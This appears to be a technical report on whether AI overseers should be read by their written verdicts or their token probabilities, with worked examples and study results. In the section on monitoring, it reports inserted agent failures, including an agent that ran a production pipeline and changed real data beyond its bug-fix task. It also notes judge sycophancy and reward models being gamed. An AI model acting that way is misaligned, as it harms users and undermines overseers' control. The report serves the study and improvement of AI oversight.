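# Whether to Trust Stated Judgments or Internal Probabilities in Future AI Overseers

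## What can be read from a model that judges other models?

An AI overseer is a model that accepts, ranks, flags or rewards another model's work. Today's overseers are judges, which are language models prompted or trained to evaluate a text or a record of actions. A judge might write "Yes" when asked whether another model's solution to a math problem is correct, or give an essay 7 points out of 10.

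A developer can use the verdict that a judge model writes. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), the model also computes a probability for every token it could write next, and a developer with access to those probabilities can use them instead. The verdict and the probabilities can lead to different judgments. Which one is more reliable will matter more as judges become more capable and people check less of what the judges approve.

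A good deal already hangs on these opinions. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, describe a typical arrangement: a model solves a problem, a judge scores the solution, the lowest-scoring solutions go to a human reviewer or back for another attempt, and the rest go straight to the user. A wrong answer with a high score therefore reaches the user unchecked. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use a judge to choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out at a computer's command line, the pooled attempts from the public leaderboard included at least one success for 98.9% of the tasks. A perfect judge could have solved nearly the whole benchmark just by picking. Their own system, with a real judge doing the picking, reached 86.5%. (The two figures need not rest on the same pool of attempts, so the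 difference is only a rough measure of what better judging could gain.)

Kwok and colleagues also use the judge's score to track an agent's progress on a task and to train other models. A judge used for training is a reward model, whose score the other model learns to increase. A reward model's mistake does more harm than a reviewer's because it teaches another model to produce more answers like the bad one, rather than letting a single bad answer through.

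### From a prompt to a probability

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, its last layer computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Suppose a judge has just read a solution and the question "Is this correct?", and suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that its vocabulary holds only three tokens: "Yes" with logit 2, "No" with logit 1 and "The" with logit 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities come to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

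A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, here "Yes". Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so it would produce "Yes" about two times in three. The chosen token joins the prompt, the model computes new probabilities, and this repeats until the reply is complete. The written verdict contains only the chosen tokens, without the probabilities they were picked from.

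### Three readouts

A readout is a procedure for extracting an opinion from a judge. The simplest is the **stated judgment**, which is the verdict, score or confidence that the judge writes in words or digits. It works with any model because it needs only the text. Stated confidence is the judge's written probability of being right, such as "80%". *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) calls this second-order prediction, because the probability is itself the thing predicted. It need not match the token probabilities at the output layer. For example, a judge can write "Yes, 80% sure" when the token "Yes" had a probability of 0.99.

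The **verdict-token probability** is the probability the judge gives to each possible verdict at the point where it is about to write one. For a yes-or-no question, Gulati and Wunder compute

$$p(\text{YES}) = \frac{Q_{\text{yes}}}{Q_{\text{yes}} + Q_{\text{no}}}$$

Here $Q_{\text{yes}}$ is the total probability, at the verdict position, of all tokens that spell a yes (such as "Yes" and "YES"), and $Q_{\text{no}}$ is the same total for a no. Dividing by their sum removes the probability of all other tokens. In the three-token example, p(YES) is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.245), or 0.73. The written verdict reduces p(YES) to one bit, so under greedy decoding, values of 0.51 and 0.99 both produce "Yes".

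On a numerical scale, the counterpart is the expected score, the sum of each score times its probability:

$$E = \sum_{g=1}^{G} p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g)$$

where $v_1, \dots, v_G$ are the tokens for the $G$ possible scores and $\phi(v_g)$ is the number that each one stands for. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, put the choice in statistical terms: greedy decoding reports the mode of the judge's distribution, and the expected score is its mean.

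An invented case shows how far apart these can be. A judge scores two answers from 1 to 5, with these probabilities:

| | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Written score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.2 |

The judge writes "4" for both A and B, so an overseer that compares only the written scores can't choose between them. The expected scores are 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × 2 = 3.1 for A and 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2 for B, which puts B clearly ahead. Wang and colleagues note that whole-number scores often tie and so miss slight preferences. But the mean hides the two peaks in A's distribution, one at "good" and one at "poor", and falls near 3, a score the judge would never write. A human reviewer might want to look at A for that reason alone.

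Not every developer can read these probabilities. Kwok and colleagues ran their scaling experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which let them read up to 20 of the most probable tokens at each scoring position, but they note that some frontier models expose no token probabilities. Wagner and Abend point out that one can often approximate the probabilities of such closed models by asking the same question a hundred times and counting the answers.

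The **string probability** is the probability a model gives to the evaluated text itself, with no question asked about it. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each computed from the context $c$ and the tokens before it:

$$P(w_1 \dots w_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid c, w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 give a string probability of 0.09. Longer texts get lower probabilities even when every token is likely. A text of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003, and one of 200 such tokens has a probability of less than one in a billion.

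Matching the lengths does not solve the problem, because string probability depends both on how well a message is worded and on how likely anyone is to send it. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "He went to the store" and "Cordelia went to the store". Both are grammatical, but a good model of English should assign the second a lower probability because people write about Cordelias less often. This effect can outweigh grammar. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigned a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about a single moon.

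Linguists deal with this by comparing minimal pairs, sentences that carry the same message and differ in one error. Hu and colleagues tested the reasoning on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. As they had predicted, string probability was poor at separating good sentences from bad ones when the sentences were not paired. An overseer seldom has minimal pairs to compare. Two solutions to a programming task can differ in almost every line, and a common mistake may well have a higher string probability than an unusual solution that works.

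All three readouts come from the model's output layer or its text, whereas a probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Verdict-token and string probabilities can both be called the judge's internal probabilities, but they differ greatly.

### Asking a model and measuring it

Like a stated judgment, a verdict-token probability depends on asking the judge whether the solution is correct. It measures how likely the judge was to reply with a given verdict. String probability is measured without asking that question.

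*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) drew the distinction in the form that later work has followed. One can feed a model the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Or one can quote the fragment in a prompt, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of the same two words as answers. A model that handled the question perfectly would give identical numbers both ways. The models of the time, from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, gave different numbers, and the direct measurement was usually more accurate.

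When Hu and Levy asked a model for a judgment, they compared its probability of "Yes" with that of "No", or of "1" with that of "2", and never scored a written answer. Their result therefore compares string probabilities with verdict-token probabilities. People sometimes cite it as evidence that probabilities are better than what a model writes, but it leaves open whether a developer should read a judge's p(YES) or its written "Yes".

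*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested whether language models favour the correct word stress. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak measured each model's preference in several ways. For the string probability, he gave the model the question and compared the probabilities of the two replies. For the forced choice, he showed the model both sentences, labelled A and B, asked it to pick the better one, and compared the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". He ran both orders to cancel out any bias toward one position. In a yes-or-no version, he showed the model one sentence at a time. All these measures come from token probabilities, but only the string probability doesn't require asking the model for a judgment.

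Pasternak suggests, with an apology for the human terms, that string probabilities test production and prompts test comprehension. A model may recognise a sentence as right and still be very unlikely to write it, for instance because it rarely puts words in capitals unasked. He checked this by marking the stressed word with random strings of symbols, which no model would ordinarily produce. Accuracy fell with both methods, but for nearly all of his seventeen models it fell further with string probabilities than with forced-choice prompts. This is a problem for using string probability to measure quality, because good work sometimes looks unusual.

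*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) shows most clearly how loosely the two kinds of probability are related. The study tested 21 open models, from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Asking the models about grammaticality and measuring their string probabilities both gave high accuracy, but the two methods agreed only weakly on individual items. Cohen's kappa was about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers also predicted its own string probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random start. Song and colleagues conclude that the models have no privileged access to their own probabilities. Pasternak cautions that this conclusion rests on null results, which seems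 fair. Either way, findings about string probabilities do not automatically apply to a judge's p(YES), or the reverse, and judging grammar differs from judging whether code works.

Under greedy decoding, the verdict is the most probable token, so flattery in a prompt can turn a "No" into a "Yes" only by raising the probability of "Yes" above that of "No". Flattery that changes the verdict therefore also distorts p(YES), which limits its use for exposing verdicts written to please. However, p(YES) can reveal a shift that has not yet changed the verdict, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.60.

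### What the score has to get right

A judge is *calibrated* when its confidence matches how often the outcome occurs. If it gives a p(YES) of 0.8 to 100 solutions and 80 are correct, it is calibrated at that level; if only 60 are correct, it is overconfident. Overconfidence can't be detected from accuracy alone. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being the better of two. A judge that reports 0.6 and a judge that reports 1.0 both pick that answer, so they are right equally often. Wang and colleagues also measure the squared difference between report and outcome, which averages 0.24 for the first judge and 0.40 for the second.

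*Discrimination* is how well a score ranks good items above bad ones, whatever its scale. The usual measure is AUROC, which compares every correct answer with every incorrect one. Each pair counts as 1 if the correct answer scores higher, 0.5 if they tie and 0 otherwise, and the AUROC is the average. If three correct answers have a p(YES) of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.55, and two incorrect ones have 0.6 and 0.3, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Converting these probabilities to written verdicts turns four of the five into "Yes". Three pairs are then ties, and the AUROC drops to 0.75.

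A score can have either property without the other. Halving every score in that example keeps the ranking but ruins the calibration. A judge that gives 0.7 to every answer in a batch where 70% are correct is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Whether an overseer needs accurate probabilities or only a good ranking depends on the decision. Gulati and Wunder show that when a reviewer can check a fixed number of answers, only the ranking matters, because rescaling the scores without changing their order selects the same answers. Many decisions have no such quota, and then the probabilities matter too. If a review costs 1 unit and an undetected error costs 20, every answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong is worth reviewing. A judge that reports a 2% chance of error when the true chance is 10% will release answers that someone should have checked,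 even if it ranks them well.

A respectable AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a judge will catch many errors when only a fixed share of answers can be reviewed. Gulati and Wunder had three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards, judge their own solutions to mathematics problems. The AUROC of p(YES) ranged from 0.70 to 0.87. The best of these judges, Qwen2.5 7B on grade-school problems, caught 31% of the errors when 5% of the answers were reviewed. Because 8.1% of the answers were wrong, a perfect ranking would have caught about 62% of the errors.

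These figures also rest on the assumption that nobody is trying to influence the judge, which an overseer cannot count on. Gulati and Wunder explicitly exclude adversaries. Judges are known to favor answers in a certain position, long answers and their own writing. They can also be sycophantic, shifting a judgment toward what someone appears to want without new evidence. And a model being trained against a reward model gets many attempts to find whatever raises its score. A judge's calibration and discrimination on ordinary answers do not show how well it will resist such pressure.

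The judge is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to match the distribution of a huge body of text. Post-training covers everything after that, mainly instruction tuning on example requests and replies, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for replies that score well. Wagner and Abend stress that the reward attaches to individual replies, not to the distribution behind them. If "Yes" is the right verdict in 70% of cases and each right verdict earns a reward of 1, a judge that writes "Yes" with probability 0.7 averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that always writes "Yes" averages 0.70. Reward alone therefore pushes the probability of "Yes" toward 1, even though "Yes" is right only 70% of the time. This effect is called sharpening. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the earlier model, which limits sharpening but does not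 eliminate it.

There is reason to distrust both a judge's stated verdicts and its internal probabilities. Post-training often relies on human feedback, so a judge may have learned to write verdicts that people approve of rather than accurate ones. This is a reason to look at its probabilities instead. But the same training may have distorted those too, and Wagner and Abend deny that token probabilities are a sound basis for estimates about the world. They advise having the model write out its probabilities, but training may also have shaped those written answers to please people.

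## How much do probabilities add to the written verdict in current judges?

The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who gave judges the same pairs of answers and compared the written score (the mode) with the expected score (the mean). They tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the specialist judge Prometheus-2-7B.

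Each test item was a prompt with a better and a worse answer. There were 2,985 items from RewardBench, covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which all the human annotators agreed. The judges scored each answer alone from 1 to 9, scored both answers in a single prompt, or named the better one. They did each of these with and without writing a short explanation first. A judge earned one point for preferring the better answer and half a point for a tie. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered every combination of four judges, three formats, prompts with and without an explanation, and five sets of items (the four RewardBench categories and MT-Bench).

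The size of the gain varied a great deal. These are the accuracies, in percent, when the judges gave no explanation first:

| Judge and format | RewardBench, written | RewardBench, expected | MT-Bench, written | MT-Bench, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, each answer alone | 84.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, each answer alone | 72.2 | 79.3 | 71.9 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o, both answers together | 87.4 | 87.6 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
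| Llama-3.1-8B, both answers together | 75.2 | 76.8 | 82.4 | 81.2 |

When they scored each answer alone, both judges gained, and the weaker one gained more. On RewardBench's reasoning items, Llama went from 64.8% to 81.9% and GPT-4o from 80.3% to 88.0%. But when GPT-4o scored both answers together, the probabilities added almost nothing, and Llama did slightly worse with them on MT-Bench. Llama's largest overall gains came when it named the better answer instead of giving scores: from 58.9% to 68.6% on RewardBench and from 63.0% to 76.5% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o gained less than a point in that format. (An explanation before the score also tends to shrink the gain, because it narrows the distribution.)

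### Why ties cause most of the loss

When Llama scored the RewardBench answers one at a time, it wrote the same number for both answers in 35% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so in 17%. On those tied pairs the expected score still picked the better answer 69% of the time for Llama and 72% for GPT-4o. Since a tie is worth half a point, the expected score should gain Llama about 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50) = 0.067 per pair, or 6.7 percentage points. The actual gap was 7.1. For GPT-4o the same sum gives 3.7 points out of 4.0. (RewardBench weights its categories equally, so the sums are approximate.)

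On pairs where the written scores differed, the two readouts were almost equally accurate, within 0.2 points on RewardBench and about one point on MT-Bench. So the probabilities seldom corrected a written preference and mostly broke ties between written scores.

To get finer written scores, Wang and colleagues tried a scale of 1 to 99. This did not help when the judges gave no explanation first. GPT-4o's written scores tied slightly more often than on the coarser scale, in 20% of pairs, and their accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. In one of the tests on the finer scale, GPT-4o gave an average probability of 0.036 to each multiple of 5 and only 0.002 to each of the numbers next to them, so most of the scale went unused. The expected score, rounded to the nearest whole number on the same scale, was 86.5% accurate, almost as accurate as the unrounded one. When the judges explained themselves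 first, the finer scale raised the accuracy of the written scores by 1.0 point for GPT-4o and 3.8 for Llama.

Ties also arise when a judge picks the better of two answers, because developers usually ask in both orders to offset position bias, and the two verdicts can conflict. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The written verdicts, "A" and "B", cancel out, but the average probability of 0.65 favours A. In a version of this test where Llama could also declare a tie, combining the written verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while combining the probabilities Llama had already computed before choosing a verdict gave 73.1%.

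However, using probabilities to break ties only helps if they favor the better answer. On RewardBench's ordinary chat items, Mistral-7B's written verdicts scored 51.0%, presumably because most of them reversed when the answers were swapped and so cancelled out. With probabilities, it scored 79.5%. On the difficult chat items, its written verdicts also scored 51.0%, but using probabilities lowered the score to 39.3%, below chance, because they revealed a preference for the worse answer that the ties had obscured.

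Probabilities can improve calibration even when they don't improve accuracy. When GPT-4o ranked all six MT-Bench answers to a prompt at once, its written ranking ordered about 86.8% of pairs correctly, compared with about 85.9% for the ranking from its probabilities. But using the probabilities reduced the squared error, which also penalises misplaced confidence, from 0.168 to 0.133. The spread of the probabilities also gives a weak signal of human disagreement, which a written score does not. When GPT-4o scored MT-Bench answers one at a time, the spread of its probabilities across scores had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the disagreement among human annotators.

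The shape of the distribution added little beyond its mean. Subtracting a penalty for the risk of a low score raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0% to 88.4%, and Llama's from 79.3% to 79.9%. Distributions with two clear peaks, which would make the mean misleading, were rare on the nine-point scale.

All four judges date from 2024, and Wang and colleagues used them without modification, with one prompt design for each format. Their results show that written scores discard usable information, but are a poor guide to how much a 2026 judge would lose.

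### Expected scores for the work of agents

Kwok and colleagues provide newer evidence on longer, harder material. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model now several generations old, compared pairs of agent records from Terminal-Bench V2, each with one successful and one failed attempt. Its written scores tied in 26.7% of the comparisons, while expected scores computed from its probabilities over 20 levels never tied.

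When Kwok and colleagues raised what they call granularity from 1 to 20, the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher rose from 73.1% to 77.5%. They define granularity as the number of score levels but also describe it as the number of token probabilities they read, so it is not entirely clear what this comparison measures. A scale with one level would give every attempt the same score, so the lower figure presumably comes from reading only the most probable token. If so, the 4.4-point difference measures the value of reading the distribution at all, rather than of using a finer scale.

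One pair of attempts separates the two effects. An agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The successful attempt checked its new query against the original on the real database, whereas the failed one checked it against a modified copy. Gemini compared the pair 100 times:

| Readout | Successful attempt higher | Tie | Failed attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
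| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Both the probabilities and the finer scale helped. But the written score was never wrong, while the expected scores ranked the failed attempt higher in 31 and 23 of the comparisons. An overseer that must pick one attempt does better with the expected score. If it can send ties to a person, 88 ties may be better than 23 errors.

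The benefit also depends on how one counts ties. Kwok and colleagues count a comparison as correct only if the successful attempt scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as a miss, whereas Wang and colleagues would give it half a point. Kwok and colleagues report that a single expected score matched the average of sixteen written scores at 74.7%, but the averaged written scores still tied in 5.5% of pairs. Breaking those ties at random would add about 2.7 percentage points, bringing the written scores to roughly 77.5%, the same accuracy the expected score achieved with sixteen readings. This agreement is not surprising, since averaging many sampled scores estimates the mean of the distribution. A developer who can make sixteen calls may therefore gain very little accuracy from the probabilities, although getting the same information from fewer calls is still useful.

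The gap was much wider on RoboRewardBench, where the judge watches videos of two robots and picks the one that made more progress on a task. With Qwen 3.6 35B, an open model, written scores were right in 70.8% of 500 pairs. Expected scores were right in 81.5% with one reading and 87.4% with eight. TOPReward, a method that asks the same model about completion and reads the probability of "true", reached 74.7%. Kwok and colleagues observe that this probability tends to jump to 1.0 almost immediately and then can't separate good progress from better. The choice of question therefore matters as well as the readout, because a yes-or-no probability can saturate and lose the same distinctions that a written score loses.

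Better questions also improved the command-line judgments. Asking separately whether an attempt met the specification, produced the right output and avoided errors gave accuracies between 75.2% and 76.4%. Averaging the answers to the three questions gave 78.3%.

Kwok and colleagues' full system combined expected scores, eight readings and all three questions to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time. The system raised this to 86.5%, a little over a third of the gain possible with a perfect judge, which would have reached 92.1%. Ties probably don't explain most of the remaining gap, because the expected scores had none.

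### Gathering evidence instead of reading a score

A judge that sees only a transcript can be wrong about what the agent delivered, and using the judge's probabilities instead of its written verdict doesn't fix that. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore had models run checks on the delivered work. Their system first extracts the agent's claims, then separately derives the task's requirements without seeing the agent's account, so that the agent cannot quietly narrow its goal. Models in other roles propose tests, run them and review the results. An ordinary program then combines the results into one of five verdicts, from "verified" down to "refuted", and no model can award a pass directly.

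They tested it on 89 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks with five recorded attempts each. All five attempts had succeeded on 50 of the tasks and none on 3, so only the other 36 tested the ability to choose:

| Method | Model | Tasks credited, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Written scores from the transcript | GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 |
| Expected scores from the transcript | DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 28 |
| Evidence from checks | GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 |

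This table does not isolate the effect of the readout, because the written and expected scores come from different models. DeepSeek V4 Flash was also judging its own attempts, and its figure is converted from the 88.0% that the scoring method's developers published for all 89 tasks. Measuring what the probabilities added would require DeepSeek's written scores or Luna's probabilities, which Luna does not provide.

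The comparison between 24 and 30 does hold the model fixed, but neither method reads probabilities. The evidence-gathering system could run programs in a reconstruction of the finished environment and took tens of minutes per attempt, while the scores took seconds per comparison. The six extra tasks show the value of more evidence and computation. The scoring rule may also have helped, because a task earned credit whenever any attempt tied for first was successful, and a system with only a few possible verdicts can easily produce ties. The difference between 28 and 30 is only two tasks.

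Sun and colleagues attribute their lead partly to bunching in the older method's scores, 77% of which fell between 0.45 and 0.55. This is less telling than it looks. The method of Kwok and colleagues rescales each score $R$ to lie between 0 and 1, and then converts the difference between two attempts into a preference:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i - R_j)}}$$

Much of the bunching comes from the formula, because the difference cannot exceed 1 and so the preference always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Even a preference of 0.55 requires a difference of 0.20, almost four steps on a 20-level scale.

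A single example makes the case for gathering evidence clearer. One task asked for a fast routine to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue and a matching eigenvector. The benchmark tested one random matrix of each size for correctness and passed the agent's program. The evidence-gathering system tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix for which the program's answer failed the check printed in the task. A judge working from the transcript would have had to notice the numerical flaw by reading the code, and its p(YES) could only reflect whether it had noticed. Running checks can also fail. On a document-ranking task, the same system verified a wrong answer because it treated the agent's own calculation as the truth.

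### The same score from different models

Many oversight systems act on the score itself, for example by sending every record with a severity of 7 or more to a person. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) shows how much such a rule depends on the judge. Apollo Research, which builds monitors for AI agents, inserted failures such as leaked passwords and unauthorised deletions into 2,904 records of coding agents. It then had 16 models read the records and score the severity from 1 to 10, using the same detailed instructions.

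In one record, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline and changed real data. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2, Claude Opus 4.8 a 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro a 6 and GPT-5.5 a 7. In another record, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file and correctly noted that such tokens are public by design. The reference severity was 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it a 1, Opus 4.8 a 3, GPT-5.5 a 7 and GPT-5.4 Nano an 8. With a threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 would flag both records and Opus 4.8 would flag neither.

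These examples show disagreement and are not typical. Opus 4.8's ranking of the records had a correlation of 0.90 with the reference, and GPT-5.5's scores differed from the reference by 0.90 points on average. The reference came from language models that were told which failure Apollo Research had inserted. Apollo's staff adjusted that process until it matched their own view in 99 of 100 cases, but the reference may still share biases with the judges.

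Apollo Research used only written scores. Probabilities would not remove disagreement about how serious an incident is, because a judge that rates an incident as minor will put most of its probability on low scores, so the mean will also be low. Consistent with this, asking the strongest models again barely improved their scores, since repetition averages out a model's random variation but not its habitual leniency or severity. Averaging scores from different models worked better. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 together had an average error of 0.85 points, although Apollo Research chose that pair after seeing the results. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, so the best combinations used models from different developers.

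The stability of the stronger models also suggests that using expected scores instead of written ones would make little difference for them. If a model writes a 5 nearly every time, the mean of its distribution is close to 5. Two records that both received a 5 might still differ in the very small probabilities of other scores, which are too rare to appear in a few samples, but nobody can test that on a model whose probabilities are unavailable.

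### Who can read the probabilities?

That restriction now covers several of the models a developer would most want as judges:

| Model | Developer | Token probabilities available? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | OpenAI | Yes | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | No | Kwok and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | No | Sun and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | No | Kwok and colleagues |
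| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | Yes, up to 20 per position | Kwok and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | Yes | Sun and colleagues |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Alibaba | Yes | Kwok and colleagues |

The table describes particular models, and a developer's other models may differ. OpenAI let researchers read GPT-4o's probabilities but does not let them read those of its successors. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can read all of its probabilities, so researchers must often choose between a stronger judge that gives only a written verdict and a weaker one whose probabilities they can read.

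Repeated sampling is the simplest workaround, and it recovers part of the loss. Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write scores from 1 to 10 for pairs of Terminal-Bench attempts. With one score per attempt, accuracy was 74.9% and 10.9% of pairs tied. Averaging sixteen scores per attempt raised accuracy to 79.1% and cut ties to 5.0%, but required sixteen times as many calls.

In a two-stage workaround, GPT-5.5 wrote out its reasoning about a pair of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the attempts after reading them and the reasoning. With a single reading, the expected score from Gemini's probabilities was right in 80.1% of cases, and there were no ties. GPT-5.5's written scores were right in 74.9% of cases, 5.2 points lower, but this figure again counts ties as misses. Ties made up 10.9% of cases, so settling each with a coin toss would have raised the written scores to 74.9 + 10.9 / 2 =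 80.4%. With sixteen readings, the two-stage method reached 81.2%, while written scores with coin tosses would have reached 81.6%.

Without GPT-5.5's reasoning, Gemini's expected scores were right 74.7% of the time, so the stronger model's reasoning evidently helped. Kwok and colleagues did not report what Gemini's written scores would have been after reading that reasoning, which would have shown how much the probabilities contributed. Gemini's probabilities measure how convincing it found GPT-5.5's argument. GPT-5.5 itself may have been close to the opposite verdict without showing it in the text.

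## What happens to the probabilities when the judge reasons first?

A judge that reasons before answering responds to its own argument, much as Gemini responded to GPT-5.5's when it scored attempts after reading that model's reasoning. The reasoning usually reaches a conclusion before the judge writes its verdict, and the verdict token mostly copies that conclusion. The token's probability then measures agreement with the reasoning, so a developer can learn little from it about how doubtful the case was.

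### How a line of reasoning fixes the verdict

Suppose a judge is checking a proof with one doubtful step. If it has to answer immediately, it might give "Yes" a probability, p(YES), of 0.7. If it reasons first, it will at some point discuss the doubtful step, where "this holds because" and "this fails when" may both be likely continuations. If it samples "this holds because", it computes every later token from text that includes those words, so it goes on to justify the step and ends with "the proof is correct". "No" would then contradict the text, so p(YES) rises to perhaps 0.99. If it samples "this fails when" instead, p(YES) ends up near 0.01.

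The doubt is still there, but it now shows up as a difference between runs. If $x$ is the case and $r$ is a line of reasoning, the judge's overall probability of answering "Yes" is

$$P(\text{Yes} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(\text{Yes} \mid x, r)$$

If 70% of the lines end in approval with a p(YES) of 0.99, and 30% end in rejection with a p(YES) of 0.01, the sum is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696. A developer who reads the verdict token after one line sees only 0.99 or 0.01. (The sum need not equal the judge's immediate p(YES), because reasoning can turn up errors that a quick verdict misses.)

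Wang and colleagues call this sharpening. Reinforcement learning can build sharpening into a model's weights, but here it happens within a single reply and needs no further training. They measured it by comparing the standard deviation of each judge's distribution with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. These are the averages, with all scales converted to run from 0 to 1:

| Judge and format | RewardBench, no explanation | RewardBench, explanation first | MT-Bench, no explanation | MT-Bench, explanation first |
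|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, each answer alone | 0.103 | 0.039 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4o, naming the better answer | 0.065 | 0.002 | 0.114 | 0.012 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, each answer alone | 0.101 | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming the better answer | 0.318 | 0.215 | 0.331 | 0.186 |

For a choice between two answers, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a value of 0.002 corresponds to a probability of about 0.999996 for the chosen answer. GPT-4o's 0.065 without an explanation corresponds to 0.996, so its distribution was already very sharp. Llama kept more of its spread, and its 0.215 after an explanation corresponds to about 0.95.

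The spread lost when the judge reasons first had contained useful information. When the four judges scored RewardBench answers one at a time, dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of the expected score by an average of 6.5 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of the written score by only 1.4. Some information remained even with the explanation, since a sharp distribution over nine scores can lean slightly to one side. The expected score was still more accurate than the written one, by 2.3 points for GPT-4o and 3.1 for Llama.

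### When reasoning is worth the loss

Explanations helped most when a small judge had to name the better of two answers. On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B was right 75.4% of the time with an explanation and 33.4% without one, using its probabilities in both cases. The same model reached 81.6% by scoring each answer alone with no explanation, so changing the question helped more than adding an explanation. For GPT-4o, an explanation raised accuracy on MT-Bench from 85.9% to 87.3% but lowered it on RewardBench from 90.5% to 88.6%. When GPT-4o named the better answer, its squared error was always lowest without an explanation, so on MT-Bench the explanation made it right more often but made its probabilities less trustworthy.

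*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) allowed much longer explanations than those. Open models of up to 14 billion parameters judged whether a student model's answer matched a reference answer, giving written verdicts under limits of 10 and 8,192 tokens. On mathematics, the shorter limit produced more accurate verdicts for 8 of the 13 judges that could work under both, presumably because comparing two numbers takes little thought. On general reasoning, the longer limit was better for 8 of the 13. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% when judging answers to WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to. An overseer without a reference answer has a harder job than these judges, so it probably needs to reason more often.

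### A verdict probability that never fell below 0.99998

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) is the most direct study of a reasoning judge's verdict token. The judges received factual claims with evidence collected by human fact-checkers and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. The title refers to the error of picking one side when the evidence points both ways. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

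Xu wanted to know whether "conflicting" had been a close second when the judge chose a different verdict. He read the token probabilities of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which had to fill in a reasoning field before a verdict field. Across 279 replies, the verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. In 57 of these replies, the judge had picked a side on a claim that the dataset labels as conflicting, and "conflicting" was not among the twenty most probable tokens in any of the 57. Xu concludes that the verdict token records a decision the judge has already made in its reasoning.

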